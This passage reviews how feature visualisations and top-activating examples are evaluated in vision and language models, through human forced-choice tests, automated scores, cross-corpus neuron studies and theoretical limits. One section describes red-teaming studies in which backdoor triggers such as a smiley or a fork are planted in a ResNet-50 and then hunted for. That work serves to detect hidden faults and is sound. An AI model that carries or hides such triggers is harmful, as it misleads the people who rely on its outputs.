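For about ten years after Erhan and colleagues' paper, researchers mostly judged pictures of hidden units by looking at them. A picture can look clear and still give the wrong idea of what activates a unit. A stricter check is to show people pictures for a unit and ask them to predict how it responds to a new image. This test can also compare synthetic images with top-activating photographs.

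### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that many later studies adapted. In its full form, each trial works as follows:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly on the other.
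2. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly.
3. The participant picks the query that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The program shows the correct answer.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 82% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of the trials.

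The units were channels of Inception V1. The synthetic references were made with the method in *Feature Visualization*, and the natural references and all the queries were ImageNet photographs. The ± values below are two standard errors.

| Participants | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| 23 | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
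| 23 | one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Synthetic images clearly helped, since participants without any references scored close to chance. But photographs helped more in every arrangement, which surprised the team, who had included them only as a baseline. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster, and with more confidence, when they saw photographs. A few said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret.

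Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew convolutional networks. They also compared randomly chosen units with units that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially interpretable. The hand-picked units were slightly easier, but not significantly so. This is some evidence that published pictures are not highly unrepresentative, though a study with so few participants could miss a modest difference.

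### How far natural queries favour natural references

The queries were photographs from the same extreme end of the activation range as the natural references. Photographs may be easier to match to other photographs than to synthetic images. They also share incidental details, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. A participant who wrongly concludes that an aeroplane unit detects sky will still pick the right query if one shows an aeroplane in the sky and the other shows a bowl of soup.

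Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. The sky is a useful clue for that, because it predicts the unit's activation on most photographs. But the test can't show whether a participant knows what causes the activation, or could predict the response to an unusual input, such as an aeroplane in a kitchen or a patch of noise. The test includes no such inputs, though synthetic images might be the better guide to them.

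The team also chose the most extreme queries to measure the best performance people could reach. They warned that the results might not hold for photographs with less extreme activations.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Advocates of synthetic images argue that optimisation isolates what causes an activation. If so, synthetic images should be especially useful for predicting what happens when someone changes a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

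The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies of each, covering a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Both copies come from the same photograph, so recognising its general subject is not enough to choose between them.

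The team collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 online workers and two of the researchers. Each worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine top-activating photographs;
- five photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square;
- no references at all.

Accuracy was about 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the three alternatives, and 60% with no references. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the others. Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was about 63% accurate, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area.

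Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores, because the two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers. Participants did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

Photographs had a large lead over synthetic images in the original test but no lead in this one. The change of participants doesn't explain the difference, because Zimmermann and colleagues found the lead again when they repeated the original test with online workers. Part of the lead may have come from incidental details, which are less useful when both queries come from the same photograph. The new task may also have been too hard for any kind of reference to do much better than another.

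The task is a fairly coarse test of whether participants understand what causes a unit to respond. A 90-by-90 square covers about 16% of a 224-by-224 image, so it can hide a dog's eye and much of its face. Knowing that the unit responded only to the eye might therefore not help a participant. A single-colour square also makes a photograph slightly unnatural, but the rest of the image is still an ordinary photograph.

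Newer synthetic images may do better than those from the 2017 recipe, as the pictures from *VITAL* did in a similar test. But that test compared only synthetic images, so it does not show whether any newer method is better than photographs.

### Larger models and harder queries

Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, dates from 2014 and has only 6.8 million parameters. One might expect larger models to be easier to understand, because they have more units and so might not need to represent several features with one unit, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the forced-choice test on 767 units from nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, and two had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900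 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Accuracy with natural references was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Natural references were more helpful than synthetic ones for every network, even an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the type of network for which Engstrom and colleagues had obtained readable images without regularisers. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less helpful than photographs.

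This comparison may be somewhat unfair to synthetic images, because researchers had developed the method for generating them mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the term that makes the images differ from each other, but they could not redesign the whole method for each network.

For two of the networks, they then replaced the most strongly activating query photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than one of these. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Participants did worse still at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the team tried only with natural references.

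The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that units respond to one thing at the very top of their range and to something else lower down, which would have made the harder test unfair. The results on the harder queries show that a score of 80% overstates how well people understand a unit, even on photographs. They are also evidence that extreme queries were not the only reason synthetic images did badly in the original test.

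Participants can also score above chance without understanding what activates the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they reached 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could still match one query to the weakly activating references and choose the other.

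In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own, so their order reverses. Small differences between networks in this test therefore mean little. Elimination is less of a problem when comparing photographs with synthetic images, because photographs also did better when participants saw a single strong reference and no weak ones.

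### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to people's judgements. Let $f(q, e)$ be the similarity between a query $q$ and a reference $e$, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references. For each query, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

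$$\Delta(q) = \underset{e \in E^+}{\text{mean}}\, f(q, e) \;-\; \underset{e \in E^-}{\text{mean}}\, f(q, e)$$

It then compares the strongly activating query $q^+$ with the weakly activating query $q^-$:

$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\left[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability of a correct choice. Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for $q^+$ and −0.1 for $q^-$, so the program favours the correct query. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

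The earlier *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an older similarity measure, which matched people's results mainly in a network's early layers. The new score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. The highest possible correlation is about 0.82, because each unit's human score comes from only about 30 responses and so varies randomly.

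The score also worked on units that people had not yet seen. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used it to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then ran the test with 236 people. As predicted, the participants did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Most of the variation between networks came from their least interpretable units, some of which scored near chance. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. During a single training run, a ResNet-50's score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then also declined as its accuracy improved. The team suggests that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours,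 and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, when its weights were random. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, which is enough to make their top images look alike. So a high score does not show that a unit has learned anything.

DreamSim compares images without forming any description of the unit, yet it predicts people's accuracy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. People may therefore also be able to pass the original test by matching overall appearance, without being able to name what the unit responds to.

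### Naming units from synthetic images

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) made 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet. They used Plug and Play Generative Networks, which use an image generator to search for images that activate a unit. Five or six people judged each unit. They saw its images in a 10-by-10 grid, decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did.

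| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

With so few judges, the 80% threshold allows at most one person to disagree. If people had answered "yes" at random about 21% of the time, fewer than 1% of the hidden units would have passed. The pictures therefore showed recognisable objects for some hidden units, but not for many. For the output units that passed, the names matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly 95.4% of the time, compared with only 34.1% and 23.3% in the two hidden layers.

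These figures don't mean that over 95% of the hidden units are incomprehensible. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and many hidden units respond to these. The generator may also have drawn some objects badly. In the study of scene networks by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, workers who looked at real photographs and could name any theme found a common one for far more units.

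The results are also compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found for synthetic images, although they used a different network and method. A synthetic image of swirling orange fur can help someone choose between a photograph of a fox and one of a bathtub, even if it doesn't look like any particular object.

### Tests of sparse autoencoder features and other directions

All these tests studied individual channels or neurons, so polysemantic units may have lowered the scores. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) repeated the forced-choice test with directions in a layer instead of single units. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative entries. For each of 80 neurons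 in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG-16, they took the 300 images that activated it most and extracted ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

Across three experiments with 481 participants, the directions were consistently easier to understand than the neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16, but only when the comparison used directions.

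The evidence for sparse autoencoders is less clear. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automated score to two types of autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original layer. The score is higher when the top images look alike overall, so it may miss a feature whose images share only a small detail.

Recent tests with people often omit synthetic images or combine them with photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a study in which 16 people rated autoencoder features and neurons by looking at real images. The study used real images because optimised images tend to be less interpretable in vision transformers.

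Other researchers test people on more than the top images. Chiaburu and colleagues asked participants to describe two autoencoder features from five strongly activating images each, then to predict the activation in 16 patches of each of ten new images, half of them random. Participants took 25 minutes on average for the two features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a cheaper test of written descriptions, in which online workers marked which of 90 images per neuron contained the described concept. Descriptions based only on the highest activations were too narrow, as Paulo and colleagues had found for text.

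Colin and colleagues (2026) also replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. For each autoencoder feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it responded in each photograph. They then either wrote a short description of the feature or clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph.

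The team scored each click by its rank among all the pixels in the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. For a click above the average, the score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

If the average is at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. A click at the average scores 0.5, whether the feature responds in one small spot or across half the image.

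The study covered six vision transformers: two trained on labelled photographs and four more general models trained without such labels. The table gives the median click score as a percentage, the average similarity between people's descriptions of the same feature, and their average confidence on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
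| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four general models all scored below ViT-B, the labelled network of similar size. Features that responded in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand, and the networks' average scores closely tracked how localised their features' responses were. With only six networks, other causes are hard to rule out. Participants saw all the kinds of reference together, so the results do not show how much the synthetic image contributed.

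People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. It was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions.

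## What the most activating inputs leave out

Someone can find a clear theme in a unit's top-activating examples, correctly predict its response to similar inputs, and still be wrong about what the unit responds to overall. Another dataset might have suggested a different theme, and weaker activations might have a different cause.

### One neuron, several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the last layer of the language model BERT. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from four text collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special token to each sentence, and the team used that token's 768 activations to represent the whole sentence, so each neuron has one activation per sentence.

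The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In those from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each set looks easy to interpret, but the three interpretations have nothing in common.

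To find out how common this is, the team looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. There were 25 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, 33 sets of top sentences for random directions (each a random mixture of all the neurons), and 29 sets of random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were random. They counted as a pattern any property shared by at least three sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

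| Sentences in the set | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The sample was small. The published breakdown lists only 25 sets for neurons, between five and eight per corpus, so the two annotators can't have examined all 25 neurons in all four corpora.

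Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, who could name any pattern they saw, found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a clear theme is weak evidence that BERT uses a particular neuron to represent it. Bau and colleagues' earlier rotation test on an image classifier found fewer concepts in random directions than in individual units, but it counted only matches with a fixed list of concepts.

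Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction often come from the same cluster and so share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest along a direction may differ between corpora. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

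A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of top-ten places. Even when the team left out the most unusual 10% of sentences, the neurons still seemed to change meaning between corpora.

Some directions do have a stable meaning. The team sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but this is nearly four times the rate expected if the corpora were unrelated.

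Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. It is best to rank the inputs from each dataset separately. When the team compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges of values overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, one corpus would have filled all ten places in a joint ranking.

Findings about sparse autoencoder features also depend on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of one autoencoder's features were never active on their sample of web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the training data. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it is specific to one of them. That explanation is less convincing for their results on two collections of general web text, where the ten features with the best simulation scores in one collection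 overlapped with the top ten in the other less than expected by chance.

The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures, even when the scores changed. The features may have kept their meaning, or the measures may have been too coarse to detect a change. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers report the corpus's name, size and subject matter, how they selected the examples, and how many random samples they tried.

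### The rest of the activation range

Even with a good dataset, the top examples cover only a small part of what a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a channel of ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Older methods that describe only the top images identify the snow but not the dogs.

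Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on photographs of snow, which make up 1% of a dataset, and 0.8 on photographs of dogs, which make up 10%. If no photograph shows both, every top example will show snow, even though dogs account for four times as much of the unit's total activation.

To measure how much the top examples miss, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn. For each of 50,000 photographs $x$, they computed an effect $I(x)$, which combines the changes in the network's error and accuracy. If $x_{(1)}$ is the photograph that activates the channel most, $x_{(2)}$ the next, and so on, the top $k$ of the $n$ photographs account for this share of the total effect:

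$$T(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

| Photographs | Share of effect, average over all channels | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 photographs has almost nine times the average effect, but together they make up only 0.03% of the 50,000 photographs. MILAN bases its descriptions on 15 images and CLIP-Dissect on about 100.

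Weak activations affect the network's output even if they are only interference from superposition, and an interpretation that leaves them out will predict the unit's activation less accurately. Oikarinen and Weng's measurement doesn't rule out that they are interference, because it counts the size of each effect, whether the unit helped the network or harmed it.

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

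$$s(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c_i$, such as "ski" or "dog", and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The program chooses up to ten concepts and fits their weights to activations across the whole range. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. These linear explanations also scored clearly higher than four other methods in an evaluation by online workers in *Beyond Top Activations*.

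Even these explanations leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Replacing a channel's activations with their average changes the network's error. Replacing them with activations predicted from the explanation instead reduced that change by only 7%, compared with 2% for CLIP-Dissect.

Mid-range examples can also reveal a bias that the top examples don't show. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They placed many of the training squares on the left, so the network could partly rely on position. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and showed no sign of this bias. Of six random images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, and two were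 squares elsewhere.

Six images is a small sample, and the team studied an output unit, not a hidden one. But measuring accuracy wouldn't have revealed the bias either, because this level of bias slightly improved the network's results on unbiased images. O'Mahony and colleagues also used mid-range examples to retrain networks on two photographic benchmarks, which made the networks rely less on such shortcuts.

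The usual remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activations, but the result depends on how one divides that range. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 inputs, with 9,000 activations between 0 and 1, 900 between 1 and 2, 90 between 2 and 3, and 10 between 3 and 4. If one sorts the inputs by activation into ten groups of equal size and draws four from each, 36 of the 40 examples will have activations below 1, and there is a 66% chance that none will exceed 2. Drawing ten from each of the four bands would include all ten of the strongest inputs, but it would greatly overstate how common they are.

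Paulo and colleagues sampled from ten equal groups, so having mostly weak examples may be one reason some of their descriptions became too vague. They also showed the describing model each example's activation, which should help it tell weak responses from strong ones.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept its own range of a neuron's activation. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activation on examples of the concept, then sets a range such as $\mu \pm \tau\sigma$. For instance, if activations average 1 for dogs and 2 for snow, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, setting $\tau = 2$ gives ranges of 0.6 to 1.4 and 1.4 to 2.6. A larger $\tau$ covers more examples but makes the ranges overlap. The method also needs a list of concepts in advance, so it can't discover concepts that aren't on the list.

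*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence in favour of using top examples. For neurons that respond to text, descriptions based on five of the top 20 examples scored 0.240, compared with 0.149 for those based on five random examples. But the test examples also came from the top 20, which favours descriptions based on top examples. Random examples are also a poor substitute for sampling across the neuron's activation range, since many of them may hardly activate it.

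### Inputs that the dataset lacks

No amount of sampling from a dataset can show how a unit responds to inputs the dataset doesn't contain, but a generative model sometimes can, because it may give those inputs a small probability.

If one image is a million times less probable than another under the prior, the tilted distribution assigns higher probability to the rarer image once its activation is higher by more than $13.8/\beta$. A strong enough activation can therefore outweigh the prior, provided the model can produce the image at all.

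Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthetic images help people find unexpected responses. They planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50, each of which makes the network mislabel images that contain a certain trigger. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley. Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label an image "cicada". Because the team had chosen the triggers, they could check whether people identified them correctly.

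The team tested nine ways of making or finding images that might reveal a trojan's trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and people using the best single method were correct 49% of the time. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No method worked on the style triggers.

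Most of the best methods used a strong data prior. Two used an image generator to make patches that caused the network to give the wrong label. Another started from such patches and searched for real images that the network represented similarly. But one of the best methods had no model of photographs and used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, much like the indirect encoding in the fooling-image study. Images made with the Fourier parametrisation were among the least helpful.

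For each trojan, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of every unit in the layer before the output, one at a time, and selected the ten that most increased the wrong label's score. Pictures of these ten units helped people less than pictures of the output unit. The researchers suggest that the network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that each unit also responds to irrelevant things. So even good pictures of the individual units may not show what the units do together.

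*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record on the original test. A second challenge was to identify four secret triggers by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | How it searched | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Real images similar to synthetic patches | 1 |
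| Prototype Generation | Pixels, with only weak priors | 3 |
| FEUD | A synthetic patch, then a text description and a diffusion model | 3 |
| TextCAVs | A list of concepts in words, without images | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from an image generator | 4 |

With only five entries and one network, the results can't show how strong a prior should be. Prototype Generation deliberately uses weak priors, to avoid sensible-looking details that the network had not learned. It also reports that maximising a class's score tended to hide the trigger behind the ordinary features of the class. Changing the objective to reduce this still left the problem to some extent. Maximisation can therefore miss something the network responds to, even when the search is free to produce the right input.

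Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with an ordinary one, which someone investigating an unfamiliar network may not have. Casper and colleagues also warned in 2023 that planted triggers usually have a strong effect, so they may be much easier to find than real faults. Style triggers were still hard to find in 2024.

### Do synthetic images take the same path?

A synthetic image can show something that the dataset lacks, but the network may process it very differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether this happens in Inception V1. They used the method in *Feature Visualization* to synthesise images for the network's output units, whose correct meaning is known.

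In each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two sets of activations, their normalised score is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

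A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. For example, if photographs have a correlation of 0.5 within a class and 0.3 between classes, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.34 with photographs of its class would score 0.2.

The scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a synthetic "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

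That conclusion is a little too strong for the early layers. A good picture of a cat could have unusual edges and colours, as a drawing does. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences, but they expect a useful picture to match photographs in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, and these pictures mostly did not. The check covered only output units, so it does not show how much images for hidden units would differ.

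Some researchers recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods, such as looking at real examples. They also showed that people can build a network whose visualisations do not match its behaviour on natural images.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives perhaps the best reply. Its method starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and changes it to increase the activation, with a penalty that keeps the activations $f_\ell$ of an early layer close to their original values:

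$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise that the program applies to both images. The method also uses the Fourier parametrisation. In a check modelled on one by Geirhos and colleagues, the accentuated images were more similar to photographs of the class than the photographs were to each other. Without the penalty, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary synthetic images. Too strong a penalty preserved the similarity in the early layers but reduced it in the later ones.

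The penalty rewards natural activations in one layer, so good results near that layer are not surprising. Starting from a photograph can also mislead, because the method can add parts of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana in which the network had detected nothing like a bus. *Feature Accentuation* therefore hides the changes in regions that contributed little to the original activation.

A test with people used photographs that strongly activated a unit but differed from its usual top examples. Participants predicted the unit's response to similar photographs with 58.4% accuracy using accentuated images, 55.9% using the top examples and 50.3% without help. The paper describes the gain as significant, but the advantage over real examples is small, at 2.5 points, and each figure has a stated error of about 5 points.

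*VITAL* reports that photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters in the layer before ResNet-50's output. Images made with the Fourier method gathered in one place, far from all the photographs. VITAL's images fell near the centres of the right clusters, as expected from a method that matches the activations of real images. Images from DeepInversion, another method, also fell into the right clusters, but people could hardly recognise a dog in them. So natural activations in one late layer do not guarantee a recognisable picture.

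A data prior can therefore reduce the difference between how the network processes synthetic and natural images. Real examples avoid this difference completely because they are natural inputs. The network should also process images from a good generator more like natural images than it does those from a weak prior, but one would have to run the check on them to confirm this. Even an image that the network processes like a natural one shows only one of the inputs that activate a unit.

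### What a maximum reveals about the whole function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how accurately one can predict a unit's activation for any other input $x$ from its extremes. They treat the unit as a function $f(x)$ of $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that a visualisation reveals the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as those two activations.

One can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The error is then at most

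$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same highest and lowest activations on which the method's error is at least this large for some input. In general, a method can't even reliably predict whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it never falls when a pixel value rises, is not enough to change this.

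Two linear units with two pixels show why:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Two hidden units can both have their highest activation, 1, at $(1, 1)$ and their lowest, 0, at $(0, 0)$. Their visualisations are then identical, even if at $(1, 0)$ the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

In this case, the fixed norm in Erhan and colleagues' objective would solve the problem. The best input for a linear unit then points in the same direction as its weights. The highest and lowest activations give the length of the weight vector and the constant, which together with the direction determine the whole function. This works only because we know the unit is linear, and units in deeper layers are not.

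Geirhos and colleagues found few other cases where the extremes are enough. They are enough if the function is constant, or linear with only one input. If the activation can change only slowly with the input, and the limit on its rate of change is known, the extremes can at least show which of them the activation is closer to.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that pictures are useless in practice. People who were shown synthetic images predicted activations better than chance. The theorems also cover every possible image, including static, but most users want to predict a unit's activation on ordinary inputs.

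The theorems still apply when a data prior makes the maximum more realistic, because the activation on one realistic input is little evidence about the activation on others. But the prior can help by specifying the inputs on which an interpretation has to work. One can then test the interpretation on random examples from that distribution. Suppose a description correctly predicts whether the activation will be high or low on all 300 random examples. If it were wrong on 1% or more of such inputs, the chance of this result would be less than 5%.

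Many units are active on only a small share of inputs, so a test of a unit's description should also include a separate random sample of active examples. Otherwise, a description that always predicts a low activation could easily pass. The examples must be random within each group, so they can't be only the top-activating ones. Even then, the test does not cover inputs from another distribution, such as photographs with a smiley pasted in.
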